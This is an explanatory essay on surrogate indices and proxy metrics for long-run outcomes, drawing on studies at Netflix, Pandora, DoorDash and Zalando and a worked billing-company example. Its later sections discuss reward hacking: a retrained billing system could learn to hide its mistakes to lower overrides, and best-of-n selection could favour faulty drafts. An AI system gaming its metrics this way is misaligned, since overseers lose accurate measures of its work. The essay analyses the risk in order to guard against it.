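Athey and colleagues tested their method on Greater Avenues to Independence, a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s that assigned welfare recipients to training at random. They had nine years of employment data from Riverside, Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. For Riverside, they set aside the long-run results and kept the information on who had received training. For the other three, they did the reverse, and used the 13,725 people there as the old records. They then forecast Riverside's nine-year result from its early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments.

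The programme in fact raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far (points) | Index forecast of the nine-year effect (points) | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

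With six quarters of data, the index came very close to the nine-year result. The raw effect at six quarters was nearly twice the long-run effect, because the programme's benefits later faded.

An index using only one quarter of data missed most of the effect. Because the researchers also had the full data for Riverside, they could test surrogacy by checking whether training still helped predict employment after they accounted for the proxies. With proxies from one quarter, training was still associated with employment 5.2 points higher. With proxies from six quarters, the remaining association was 0.4 points and no longer statistically significant.

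Comparability failed the test even with six quarters of early records. Employment in Riverside averaged 1.1 points lower than among people elsewhere with the same early records. The forecast may have stayed accurate because a gap that is the same for everyone lowers the treated and untreated groups equally, so it cancels out when the two are compared. It would not cancel out if the gap varied with the proxies.

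The researchers knew that six quarters were enough only because they could compare their predictions with the actual long-run results. They propose a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies, so that later users would know which proxies to collect and for how long.

### Netflix's 200 tests

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked how often an index would have led Netflix to the right launch decision. The 200 tests covered personalisation algorithms and included 1,098 test arms, each a new version that Netflix compared with the existing one. The index used a metric's values for a member on the first 14 days to predict that member's daily average over 63 days. It was a linear model with a separate weight for each day, and the researchers fitted the weights to data from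 before the test or from a similar test.

They then compared the conclusion that Netflix would have drawn from each method about each arm, which could be a significant gain, a significant loss or no significant difference. They report three main figures:

- The two methods agreed about 95% of the time.
- Precision was 79%. Of the arms that the index would have led Netflix to launch, 79% showed a significant gain at 63 days.
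- Recall was 65%. Of the arms with a significant gain at 63 days, the index picked out 65%.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 arms have a significant gain at 63 days. The index finds 65 of them and misses 35. At 79% precision, it also recommends about 17 arms without a significant gain. If the two methods agree on all the other arms, they disagree on about 52 of the 1,000 and agree on about 95%. The agreement rate can be high even when the index misses many improvements, because most arms show no significant difference under either method.

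The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues report that about 86.5% of the index's results and 79% of the direct results were not significant. Those shares differ by 7.5 points, so the two sets of results could have agreed at most 92.5% of the time. The baseline for judging that agreement is 79%, because a rule that called every arm insignificant would have matched 79% of the direct results.

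The errors were mostly harmless. The index never recommended an arm with a significant loss at 63 days, and some of the arms it wrongly recommended may have had real gains too small for the direct test to confirm. Zhang and colleagues argue that speed can make up for missed improvements. With 65% recall, Netflix would need about 54% more tests to find the same number of gains, but two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many. Their argument assumes that extra tests take few resources, that Netflix has enough good ideas to fill them, and that the gains from separate changes add up.

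The test was easier than forecasting a renewal. The first 14 days made up 22% of the 63-day average, so the index already included part of the outcome it was predicting. Both methods also used the same members, so a group that by chance included more enthusiastic viewers would tend to score higher at both dates. The study is good evidence for using two weeks of a metric to predict two months of it, for one kind of product change, but much weaker evidence for using overrides to predict a yearly renewal.

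### What old records got wrong at Pandora

The coefficients in an index usually come from records of ordinary behaviour, where many things vary at once. An experiment at the music service Pandora shows how misleading such records can be. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, describe how Pandora varied the number of advertisements for almost 35 million listeners over 21 months. Nine groups received different amounts, and the highest heard more than twice as many advertisements as the lowest.

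Each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening in the final month by 2.1%. The researchers then tried to estimate this effect using only natural variation among the 18 million listeners in the control group.

| Method | Estimated change in listening for one more advertisement per hour |
|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple regression | −3.5% |
| Regression with controls for age, postcode and earlier behaviour | −6.3% |
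| Regression using differences in advertisers' demand between regions and age groups | −11.5% |

The more elaborate methods gave less accurate estimates. One likely reason is that Pandora limits how often a listener hears the same advertisement. People who listen for many hours use up the available advertisements and then hear fewer per hour, so heavy listening reduces advertising, just as light advertising increases listening. Tracking the same listeners over time still overstated the effect by a factor of about three.

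The observational methods got the direction of the effect on subscriptions wrong. They suggested that more advertising would reduce sales of Pandora's paid version, which has no advertisements. In the experiment, more advertising increased those sales.

Goli and colleagues estimated how advertising affects listening, whereas a surrogate index estimates how an early signal relates to a later result. But both require separating causation from correlation in observational data, and at Pandora extra controls increased the error. Without an experiment, the billing company could not tell whether adding more client characteristics to its regression had made the override coefficient more or less accurate.

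Listeners in the experiment also responded slowly. The long-run effect on listening was about three times the effect after one month, and it took 12 to 15 months to level off. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users. The effect on listening again took over a year to level off, but the effect on subscriptions leveled off in less than six months. A company cannot assume that one waiting period will suit every outcome.

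### Why the early value of the outcome is hard to beat

An autosurrogate is the short-run value of the outcome metric itself, used to predict its long-run value. If a company wants people to use its product more over six months, the autosurrogate is how much they use it in the first week. Some companies multiply the early effect by a fixed factor to allow for later growth or decline. Netflix's index was a more elaborate autosurrogate, with fitted weights for different days.

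The industry experts convened by Sigerson and colleagues broadly agreed that a simple autosurrogate is hard to improve on. When the long-run outcome is an average of daily values, the early days are part of it. Effects rarely change sign later, so the early direction is usually right. A simple autosurrogate also needs no regression on old records, so it avoids the confounding such a regression can introduce. Staff can also understand why it moved, which matters because the experts said people lose trust in an index when nobody can explain a change in it.

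The experts mostly judged success by whether early and late results led to the same decision, which is easier than correctly predicting the size of the long-run effect. Pandora's first month showed the right direction but only a third of the long-run effect. In Riverside, the early effect on employment also had the right sign but was nearly double the long-run effect. Errors that large could reverse the decision if a change is costly to launch.

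Autosurrogates work poorly for rare events. Someone who will book a holiday next spring may only look at hotels this week, so a travel company needs signs of intent other than bookings. Some outcomes have no short-run version. For example, a one-week test can't measure the share of people active in a month. Early revenue can also predict later revenue poorly when a company can raise early revenue by making the product less engaging. Autosurrogates may also fail for a new product or a radical redesign, because early responses may differ from later ones.

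An annual renewal is close to the worst case. In a one-month experiment, about 17 of the billing company's 200 contracts would come up for renewal, or eight or nine for each version. Even those clients would have spent 11 months of the year with the old system. The company therefore has to use other proxies, which require stronger assumptions.

### Why the confidence intervals can be too narrow

An index usually gives a more precise estimate than the long-run outcome itself, but some of that precision can be false. The actual outcome for a client is either renewal or departure, while the predicted outcome might range only from 75% to 95%. Predictions vary less than outcomes, so their averages have smaller standard errors. If the proxies explain a share *R*² of the variation in the outcome, and the company treats the fitted coefficients as exact, then

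standard error with the index ≈ √*R*² × standard error with the outcome

With 100 contracts for each version and a renewal rate of about 85%, the standard error of a direct comparison is about five points. If overrides and repeat contact together explain 4% of the variation in renewals, the index reduces this to one point. The forecast gain of two points then has a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to four points, and the company might call it significant. If the proxies explained only 1% of the variation, the standard error would be half a point, so the estimate looks more precise when the proxies predict renewals less well.

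A careful analysis would widen the interval to allow for uncertainty in the coefficients, but it would still leave out the possibility that surrogacy or comparability is false. In Riverside, the forecast from one quarter had a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.7 points, far below the true effect of 6.4 points.

Athey and colleagues also calculated that, without assuming surrogacy, the programme's effect on employment could have been anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4, even with six quarters of proxies. When they dropped the comparability assumption instead, the range was from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 19.4. Most of the precision therefore comes from the assumptions, and adding users to the experiment would not make those assumptions more likely to hold.

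### Many noisy signs of a few hidden causes

Proxies can also understate an effect. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, assume that a change affects the long-run outcome only through a few hidden factors, such as a client's satisfaction. Repeat contact, late payment and unopened invoices are imperfect signs of these factors. The noise in each sign weakens its apparent relation to the outcome, so the predicted effect shrinks towards zero.

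In the simplest case there is one hidden factor with variance σ²ₛ, and each of *k* proxies equals the factor plus independent noise with variance σ²ₑ. The index then recovers this share of the true effect:

*k*σ²ₛ / (*k*σ²ₛ + σ²ₑ)

Averaging over many proxies cancels much of the noise. If the noise in each proxy has four times the variance of the factor, one proxy recovers 20% of the effect, four recover 50% and 16 recover 80%. Averaging works best when the proxies' errors are unrelated, so three measures of late payment would help less than measures of three kinds of behaviour.

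When many proxies overlap, an ordinary regression can give them erratic weights. Lal and colleagues recommend ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The penalty adds some further shrinkage but makes the weights more stable. In their simulations, ridge regression and similar methods did substantially better than selecting the few proxies most correlated with the outcome.

The method requires that a change affect the proxies only through the hidden factors. If the company had trained its system to reduce overrides, the system might do so without improving satisfaction. The noise would then no longer be independent of the version, and additional proxies would help only if the training had not affected them directly. Because noise makes a forecast too small and confounding often makes it too large, the company may not know the direction of its error.

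### Auditing a proxy by segment

An average can hide groups for whom a proxy gives the wrong signal. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a reliability score that takes this into account:

*R* = 0.6·*C* + 0.2·*D* + 0.2·(1 − *F*)

*C* is the correlation between early and late effects across past experiments, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *D* is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. *F*, the fragility rate, is the share of user segments in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction to the overall long-run effect.

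Amudala tested the score on 80 simulated experiments built from two public datasets. The best proxies scored 0.80 in the advertising data, with a fragility rate of 13%, and 0.62 in the video-recommendation data, with a fragility rate of 68%. Launching whenever the proxy improved gave the same decision as the long-run outcome in 100% of the advertising experiments and 96.7% of the video-recommendation experiments.

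Those figures provide little evidence about the score, because nearly every simulated change was beneficial. Judged by the long-run outcome, all 50 changes in the advertising data and 29 of 30 in the video data were worth launching, so a company that launched everything would have done equally well. The score also selected the same proxies as a plain correlation did.

The fragility rate compares a segment's proxy with the long-run effect on everyone, not on that segment. If a change helped most clients but hurt small ones, a proxy that correctly showed the harm to small clients would count as fragile. Chance can also flip the sign of the proxy's measured effect in a small segment. The billing company would do better to compare early and late effects within the same segment, because small clients may dispute few of their errors and their complaints may barely affect the total.

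### Learning from past experiments

A company with many completed long experiments can avoid some assumptions by studying how effects developed in the past. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, treat each past experiment as one observation and fit

effect on day *T* = *a* + *b*₁ × (effect on day 1) + *b*₂ × (effect on day 2) + …

using only the days in the early window. They fit this to the past experiments whose early effects most resemble those of the new one, then use it to forecast the new one's later effect. The method does not need the proxies to carry the whole effect. If similar changes in the past also affected customers in other ways, the coefficients will reflect that.

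The researchers examined 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, using 20 days of early data and an outcome on day 55. Treatment effects followed a significantly different pattern over time from ordinary customer behaviour (*p* = 0.00002). A model that learned from ordinary behaviour how early values lead to later ones would have misjudged how the effects developed. In about 77% of some 1,000 further tests, experiments with similar early effects also followed a significantly different pattern from the rest, which supports matching experiments by their early effects.

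However, even an experiment with a million users counts as only one data point in this method. Sigerson and colleagues note that a company needs at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and many companies have too few. Chance differences between test groups can also create a false link between early and late effects, so the regression needs a correction unless the experiments are very large. DoorDash could attempt this because it had 196 experiments, but the billing company has none.

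### Good decisions from a biased index

An inaccurate forecast can still lead to the right choice. For example, an index that doubled every effect would still rank versions correctly and distinguish gains from losses. Two of the organisations at the workshop had built indices from observational data, and both said effects on the index correlated strongly with effects on the long-run outcome. Media platforms in particular doubted they could ever remove all confounding, but the experts still thought a biased index could be useful in launch decisions.

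Netflix has judged proxies by this standard. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used 123 past A/B tests to estimate the total long-run gain from following different launch rules. A new proxy metric did better than the existing one, so Netflix adopted it and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of publication.

This defence works only if the bias is similar across the versions being compared. Two versions could have the same predicted renewal rate even if one lowered overrides by making fewer mistakes and the other by hiding them, and the billing index should favour only the first. If hiding mistakes were easier than reducing them, a company that trained its system to maximise the index would probably end up with versions that hid them.

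The company can discover such a problem only by following some users for long enough to see the real outcome. The experts agreed that validating an index requires at least some long experiments. One option is a holdback group, a random set of users whom the company keeps on an older version for a long time. Even a few long experiments can show whether an index forecasts well, although learning its weights from experiments alone takes many more.

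An index of early signals that works for changes to notifications may fail for changes to ranking, so the company needs a long experiment on the same kind of change. If the company keeps updating the new version during that experiment, a holdback measures the combined effect of all the updates rather than the effect of any one. An AI system that retrains every week would have this problem even if nobody deliberately changed its features. A permanent change also keeps affecting users after the early measurements end, so early proxies may not capture its full effect.

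The billing company's biggest obstacle is its size. To have a 90% chance of confirming a rise in renewals from 85% to 87%, it would need about 6,300 contracts for each version, and it has 200 in total. It can still check the index against results that arrive sooner than renewals, as Athey and colleagues suggest. Suppose that for six months its clerks had handled half its clients' charges on the careless screen and the other half on the old one, with 30,000 charges in each group. If clients dispute 40% of missed errors, the careless screen would eventually lead to about 600 disputes and the old one to about 240. The company would then know not to trust the forecast of higher renewals.

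## Weighting a proxy against the outcome in launch decisions

A gap of 600 disputes to 240 would settle the question of the careless screen, but most tests give less clear results. Overrides may fall by more than chance can explain while disputes barely change. The company can measure overrides precisely, but they are only loosely related to what it wants; disputes are a noisier measure but closer to it. To decide whether to launch the change, the company has to choose how much weight to give each.

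### Sensitivity and alignment

A metric is sensitive if experiments often show a statistically significant effect on it, and aligned if the changes that improve it also tend to improve the north star. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, where the north star was daily active users. Effects on more sensitive metrics tended to correlate less with the long-term effect on the north star. The early value of daily active users was the best aligned metric and the least sensitive.

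The researchers searched for weighted combinations of metrics that were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other combination did better on one property without doing worse on the other. A team still has to choose from the resulting shortlist. On more than 500 later experiments, the chosen proxy showed a significant effect 8.5 times as often as the early north star. When the long-term effect was significant, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, against about 40% for the early north star. The proxy was never significant in the wrong direction in those experiments, and in other analyses this happened less than 1% of the time.

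Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two properties into one number:

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects of changes on the proxy and on the north star, where a true effect is the effect an experiment would measure with unlimited users. The noise is the sampling variance of the estimated effect on the proxy, and the signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments. Larger experiments have less noise, so the best proxy for a small experiment may not be the best for a large one.

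Suppose a proxy has a ρ of 0.8 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 50/*n*, where *n* is the number of users in each group. The north star has a ρ of 1 with itself, but a noise-to-signal ratio of 3,200/*n*. With 2,000 users per group, the proxy scores 0.79 and the north star 0.62. With 20,000, the scores are 0.80 and 0.93. The north star overtakes the proxy at about 5,550 users per group.

Tripuraneni and colleagues used this measure to combine three metrics, with weights that changed with the size of each experiment. They tested the result on 307 experiments, using a score that rewards significant agreement with the north star metric and penalises contradiction. On experiments left out of the fitting, their proxy scored 0.67, against 0.61 for an earlier method that used the same weights for every experiment. The gain is modest, and they give no margin of error. One of the three metrics also scored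 0.61 alone, but it was significant in only 6% of experiments, compared with 18% for the combinations.

### Chou's blending rule

These methods choose a proxy to use in place of the north star. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, considers experiments that measure both, and bases the decision on

*Z* = *a*·*P* + (1 − *a*)·*Y*

where *P* and *Y* are the estimated effects on the proxy and the north star, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. The company launches the change if *Z* is significantly greater than zero. Chou chooses *a* to maximise the average gain in the north star per experiment, counting the gain as zero when the company does not launch. For reasonably large experiments, the weights on *P* and *Y* are approximately proportional to

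(Σ + (1 + z²)·2Ω/*n*)⁻¹ Γ

The symbols have these meanings:

- Σ describes how true effects vary from one experiment to another. It contains the variance of the effects on each metric and the covariance between them.
- Ω describes how individual users vary within an experiment. It contains the variance of each metric across users and the covariance between the two metrics.
- *n* is the number of users in each arm, meaning each group that receives one version. Dividing 2Ω by *n* gives the sampling error in the difference between two arms.
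- z is the number of standard errors by which *Z* must exceed zero before the company launches.
- Γ contains the covariance of the true effect on each metric with the true effect on the north star. It is the last column of Σ.

The formula works like a regression that predicts the true effect on the north star from two noisy estimates. Without noise, the north star would get all the weight, because its estimated effect would equal its true effect. The term containing Ω reduces the weight on whichever metric is noisier relative to the size of its usual effects.

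Chou's simulation uses these values, with the proxy first and a semicolon between rows:

Σ = [1, 0.08; 0.08, 0.01], Ω = [25, 8; 8, 16], z = 1.645

The proxy's true effects therefore have a standard deviation of 1 and the north star's 0.1, with a correlation of 0.8. Γ is (0.08, 0.01). With 2,000 users per arm, the calculation runs as follows:

1. (1 + z²) × 2/*n* is 3.706 × 0.001, or 0.003706.
2. Multiplying Ω by this gives [0.093, 0.030; 0.030, 0.059].
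3. Adding Σ gives [1.093, 0.110; 0.110, 0.069].
4. Multiplying the inverse of that matrix by Γ gives weights in the ratio 0.00445 to 0.00215.
5. Dividing each by their sum gives the proxy 67% and the north star 33%.

With 20,000 users per arm, the noise term is a tenth as large and the ratio becomes 0.00044 to 0.00346, so the proxy's weight falls to 11%. Below about 800 users, the formula would give the north star a negative weight, so Chou's procedure drops it and uses the proxy alone. A stricter launch standard also increases the proxy's weight: at 20,000 users, requiring significance at the 1% level instead of 5% would raise it from 11% to 19%.

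The percentages depend on the metrics' units. If the company multiplied every north-star figure by ten, so that the true effects on both metrics had a standard deviation of 1, the proxy's weight at 20,000 users would be 56% instead of 11%. Every launch decision would stay the same, because the smaller weight on the north star would offset its larger numbers. A weight of 11% therefore does not mean the proxy supplies 11% of the evidence.

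### Why larger experiments can produce more false launches

A larger experiment measures the proxy more precisely, but it cannot make the proxy better aligned. Some changes raise the proxy and do nothing for the north star, and a company that looks only at the proxy launches more of them as its experiments grow. With Chou's simulation values, the rules would launch the following shares of changes that have no effect on the north star:

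| Decision based on | 2,000 users per arm | 20,000 users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 34% | 45% |
| Blend | 31% | 21% |
| North star alone | 5% | 5% |

Among changes that don't affect the north star, half truly raise the proxy and half lower it. With unlimited users, the proxy-only rule would detect and launch all of those that raise it. About a fifth of all the rule's launches would lower the north star.

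The blend adds little in small experiments. With 2,000 users, its average gain in the north star is less than 1% larger than the gain from using the proxy alone, and with 20,000 it is about 9% larger. At 20,000, the proxy alone still slightly outperforms the north star alone, even though the north star has the higher quality score there. Requiring a significant result holds back many good changes whose effect on the north star is too small to confirm.

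Chou assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, but the main results also held in simulations where very large effects were more common. The blend requires new experiments to resemble the old ones from which the company learned Σ, though unlike a surrogate index, it does not require a change to affect the north star only through the proxy.

### Clicks and plays at Netflix

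Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests with 50 treatment arms. The north star metric was an outcome the paper calls "plays", and the proxy was clicks, an earlier step that matters less for long-term engagement. About 60% of arms had a significant effect on clicks, and 25% had one on plays. The spread of the effects on clicks was about 12 times their typical standard error, compared with twice for plays.

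The formula gave clicks all of the weight in experiments with fewer than about two million users per arm, 52% at the median size of about five million, and about 10% at 25 million. So even an experiment with millions of users can be too small to base a launch decision on plays alone.

The fitted model predicts higher returns from the blend than from either metric alone at every size in the data, and higher returns from clicks alone than from plays alone even at 25 million users. The blend's predicted lead is almost guaranteed, because Chou chose its weights to maximise returns in the same model. A stronger test would fit the weights on some experiments and measure the gain on others. The charts omit the scale for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell how much Netflix would gain.

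### When luck affects both metrics

Nobody observes the true effects in Σ, so a company has to estimate them from past experiments. The obvious method is to plot each experiment's estimated effect on the north star against its estimated effect on the proxy and fit a line. But both estimates come from the same users. If one arm happens to contain more enthusiastic people, it will have more clicks and more plays, even if the new version does nothing. For experiments of equal size,

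observed covariance = true covariance + 2 × (covariance across users)/*n*

Running more experiments does not remove the last term. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, illustrate the problem with clickbait. People who click more may also buy more, but making links more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases. If the experiments are small, the correlation between users' clicks and purchases can hide this harm, and the effects on clicks and purchases will seem to move together.

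The fault shows up in placebo experiments. Sigerson and colleagues describe randomly reshuffling which users in a past experiment count as having received each version. The true effects are then zero, but the estimated effects on two metrics can still be strongly related. With Chou's simulation values, placebo experiments would show a correlation of 0.4 between the two estimated effects and a fitted slope of 0.32, four times the true slope of 0.08. Running more placebo experiments would make the estimated slope more precise but would not correct it.

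Bibaut and colleagues found the same distortion in 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each experiment to one million users, the slope between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% larger than with 15 million. They corrected for this by estimating the covariance across users, which is easy with so many of them, and subtracting its contribution. This reduced the median error in the covariance by about 63%. They had to measure that error against their own corrected estimate from the full experiments, so the result shows that the correction helps in smaller samples, but not that the full-size estimate is right.

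Another remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into halves, estimate the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the north star from the other, then swap the halves and average the results. The version has the same true effect in both halves, but an unusually enthusiastic group in one half doesn't affect the estimate from the other. The shared luck therefore averages out, though the estimates are noisier because each uses fewer users. Chou checked the Netflix data with this method and found almost the same slope with and without splitting, so shared luck had little influence there.

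Companies need the same precaution when they compare launch rules on past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* recommends using most of the users to choose the winning version and the rest to measure its gain, then repeating this until each part of the sample has been used for measurement. If the same users serve both purposes, the luck that helped a version win also inflates the rule's measured gain. At Netflix, one new rule ranked far above another when the same users were used for both steps, but the two looked about equally good when the users were separated. The rule that Netflix adopted would have raised the total gain by an estimated 33% over the old one, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, so the evidence for an improvement was suggestive.

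Tripuraneni and colleagues separate true effects from noise with a statistical model that assumes every experiment's true effects come from one normal distribution. The noise in many of their proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the north star. Zito and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't correct their correlations for it, so some of their proxies may be less well aligned than they appear.

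### When shared noise helps to rank proxies

Correcting for shared noise gives a better estimate of alignment, but it can make a ranking of proxies worse. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) illustrates this with two candidate proxies. Candidate A has a true covariance with the north star of 1.0, and B has 0.8, so A is better. Shared noise adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, giving observed values of 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise reduces the gap between them from 0.8 to 0.2, but the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same. To rank the candidates as reliably after the correction, the company would need a standard error a quarter as large, and so 16 times as many experiments.

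This works only if proxies with more shared noise are also better aligned. In the clickbait example they are not, so choosing by shared noise would favour the wrong metric. Provenzano checked this at the retailer Zalando with 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies. He measured alignment by splitting each experiment's customers in two, and found a rank correlation of 0.65 between shared noise and alignment. But 55 of the candidates were combinations of the same 14 metrics. Among those 14 alone, the correlation was 0.50 and no longer statistically significant.

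Provenzano then simulated archives like Zalando's, but with a known correct ranking. The table gives the share of candidate pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Method | Shared noise as at Zalando | No shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only for noise in the proxy | 85% | 81% |
| No correction | 82% | 60% |
| Subtract shared noise and compare slopes | 73% | 72% |
| Subtract shared noise and compare covariance per standard deviation of the proxy | 64% | 63% |

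Every correction received the exact noise values, so poor noise estimates cannot explain the losses. The uncorrected method did well because the shared noise carried useful information, and it did badly once Provenzano removed that noise from the simulated data.

On real experiments left out of the ranking, the uncorrected method also did better on average than the methods that subtracted shared noise, but none of the individual differences was statistically significant. Scoring proxies on the same customers who triggered the launch decision inflated the uncorrected method's result by a factor of 2.26. Provenzano therefore agrees with the Netflix researchers that a fair test needs separate groups of users.

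Zalando's north star metric was very noisy. Only about 10% of the variation in its measured effects came from true effects, compared with at least 97% in the simulations that Bibaut and colleagues used to test their correction. A few experiments also dominated Zalando's results, so the 262 experiments carried only about as much information as ten equally influential ones. With a less noisy north star or many more experiments, subtracting the shared noise would eventually produce the better ranking.

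The two findings apply to different tasks. Chou's formula requires the actual size of the covariance, so a company that uses it should correct for shared noise. A company that only wants a shortlist of proxies may do better with little or no correction, once it has checked in its own data that shared noise and alignment are positively correlated.

### Blending overrides and disputes

Suppose the billing company tries a new version on 5,000 charges, keeps the old one for another 5,000, and waits for nearly all the disputes to arrive. Let *P* be the fall in the override rate and *Y* the fall in the dispute rate, both in percentage points. At March's override rate of 9.8% and dispute rate of 0.8%, the standard errors of *P* and *Y* are about 0.59 and 0.18 points. Suppose also that the true effects of past versions had standard deviations of 1 point on overrides and 0.1 points on disputes, with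 a correlation of 0.5.

The formula then gives overrides 22% of the weight and disputes 78%. A typical effect on overrides is ten times as large, so overrides still contribute nearly three times as much to the blend. But disputes can outweigh them when something goes badly wrong. September's version lowered overrides by 2.95 points and would eventually raise disputes by 2.8 points, which gives

*Z* = 0.22 × 2.95 − 0.78 × 2.8 ≈ −1.5

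The company would reject a version that it would have launched on overrides alone.

The blend cannot correct for errors that clients don't notice. If clients disputed only 8% of September's missed errors, the dispute rate would fall by 0.08 points and *Z* would be about 0.7. That is well above the 0.31 needed for significance, so the company would launch that version. The share of accepted charges that an audit finds wrong would be a safer choice for *Y*.

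Noise in the override and dispute rates could be correlated negatively or positively. When a clerk overrides a wrong charge, the client never sees the error, so the same charge rarely leads to both an override and a dispute. But if the company assigns whole clients to versions, one group may happen to have more complicated contracts, and therefore more overrides and more disputes. The company would then have to split the sample by client, so that one client's charges never appear in both halves.

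The formula also gives the proxy the most weight when the company is least able to check it. With 100 contracts for each version, renewals would be so noisy that the formula would give almost all the weight to overrides, and including renewals would provide very little protection against a version that hides its mistakes.

Few companies have enough experiments to estimate Σ well. If 15 independent experiments showed a correlation of 0.8 between the true effects, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.49 to 0.93, even with no measurement error. In Chou's simulation with 20,000 users per arm, that range corresponds to a proxy weight of 3% to 31%. The billing company has no such experiments, so it would have to guess the weights.

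Weights learned from past experiments on the billing model may also not suit changes to the clerk's screen. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms usually stop obviously harmful tests early, so their long experiments contain more evidence about good changes than bad ones. A company may therefore know least about how its proxy behaves when a change does harm.

The weights can also become outdated if the billing team starts to game the override rate, because the old weights will then lead the company to overrate versions that hide errors. Zito and colleagues recalculate their proxy every five or six months, but a system that retrains weekly would produce more than 20 versions in that time. They also recommend a holdback group that receives none of the launches chosen using the same proxy. The billing company could keep processing some charges with an old version, then audit those charges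 and the ones processed with the current version. This would show whether apparently successful launches had together reduced the number of wrong charges that reach clients.

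## Combining early and late signals in training

A company applies its signal weights only once when deciding whether to launch a finished change, but continual training applies the same weights to every update, so a mistake in them can do more damage each week. Developers can limit the damage by changing how they combine the signals, in particular how directly they train on the proxy.

### Fixed weights

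The simplest design adds the signals together:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Each *r* is a signal, such as the clerk's acceptance, and each *w* is that signal's weight. Meta's chatbot reward had this form. The developer needs a value for every signal on every output, so a model usually has to predict the scarce signals.

Suppose the billing company gives acceptance a weight of 0.7 and predicted correctness a weight of 0.3. Merging several fees into one total raises acceptance by four percentage points and lowers correctness by three. The reward rises by 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 points, so training encourages merging. Raising the weight on correctness to 0.6 and lowering the weight on acceptance to 0.4 would discourage it, but training would still favour any change that raised acceptance by six points and lowered correctness by three. With fixed weights, training tends to find changes that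 gain enough on one signal to outweigh the loss on the other.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an app for browsing and saving images, ranks recommendations. A model predicts several kinds of user action, and recommendations are ranked by a weighted sum of those predictions. An automatic search chooses the weights separately, so the team can change them without retraining the model. The team looks for weights that keep immediate engagement steady while improving measures related to retention.

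### A proxy under a constraint

A developer can build a similar condition into training. The billing company would maximise acceptance, *P*, only while quality, *Q*, stays at or above a floor, *q*:

maximise *P*(π) subject to *Q*(π) ≥ *q*

A common method is to train on *P* + λ(*Q* − *q*) and adjust λ after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*q* − *Q*))

Here η sets the size of each adjustment. The weight on quality grows while quality is below the floor and shrinks once quality is above it. The developer doesn't have to guess the exchange rate, but does have to measure quality often.

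A constraint lets quality fall to the minimum allowed. Suppose the company requires that no more than 4% of accepted charges be wrong. March's figure was 2.2%, so training could let the error rate rise by 1.8 percentage points in exchange for higher acceptance. That would mean about 160 more missed errors a month without breaking the rule.

Noise also makes the rule hard to enforce. If the company audits 300 accepted charges and wants to be 95% sure that the true figure is below 4%, it can allow at most six wrong charges in the sample. March's version would pass that test only about half the time.

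If the company can't measure quality often enough, it could instead penalise the model for moving away from its old behaviour, as Laidlaw and colleagues propose, but that would hold back good changes too.

### Filtering and ranking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders. A proxy must meet demanding standards to avoid this. The paper suggests treating learned rewards as aids to training rather than targets to maximise.

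A developer can use a proxy as a filter. The billing system would draft several versions of a charge, and the proxy would remove those the clerk would probably reject. Another method, such as a calculation from the contract, would choose among the rest. This second method must be sound, and the filter may still remove correct charges that look unusual.

A filter limits how much harm a faulty proxy can do. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a fault that gives them the highest proxy scores. Removing the lower-scoring half of all drafts only doubles the share with the fault, to 2%. But if the company generated 16 drafts of each charge and always used the top scorer, it would choose a faulty one about 15% of the time. With 100 drafts, it would do so about 63% of the time.

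The filter loses this advantage if the company keeps retraining on the drafts that pass. The faulty share could double every week and reach 32% after five weeks.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the use of imperfect reward models to choose among candidate answers. In some cases, choosing the top-scoring answer lowered the true reward from the start. This was worse when the reward model had less training data or noisier labels. A softer method that favours high-scoring answers, but doesn't always choose the highest, could reach the same peak true reward and then stay almost level. In other cases, the true reward fell or stayed flat as the number of candidates grew, then suddenly rose. A developer therefore can't always find the best number of candidates by stopping at the first decline.

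### Rewarding a prediction of the later outcome

A developer can also train on what the early signals predict:

*R* = E[*Y* | early signals]

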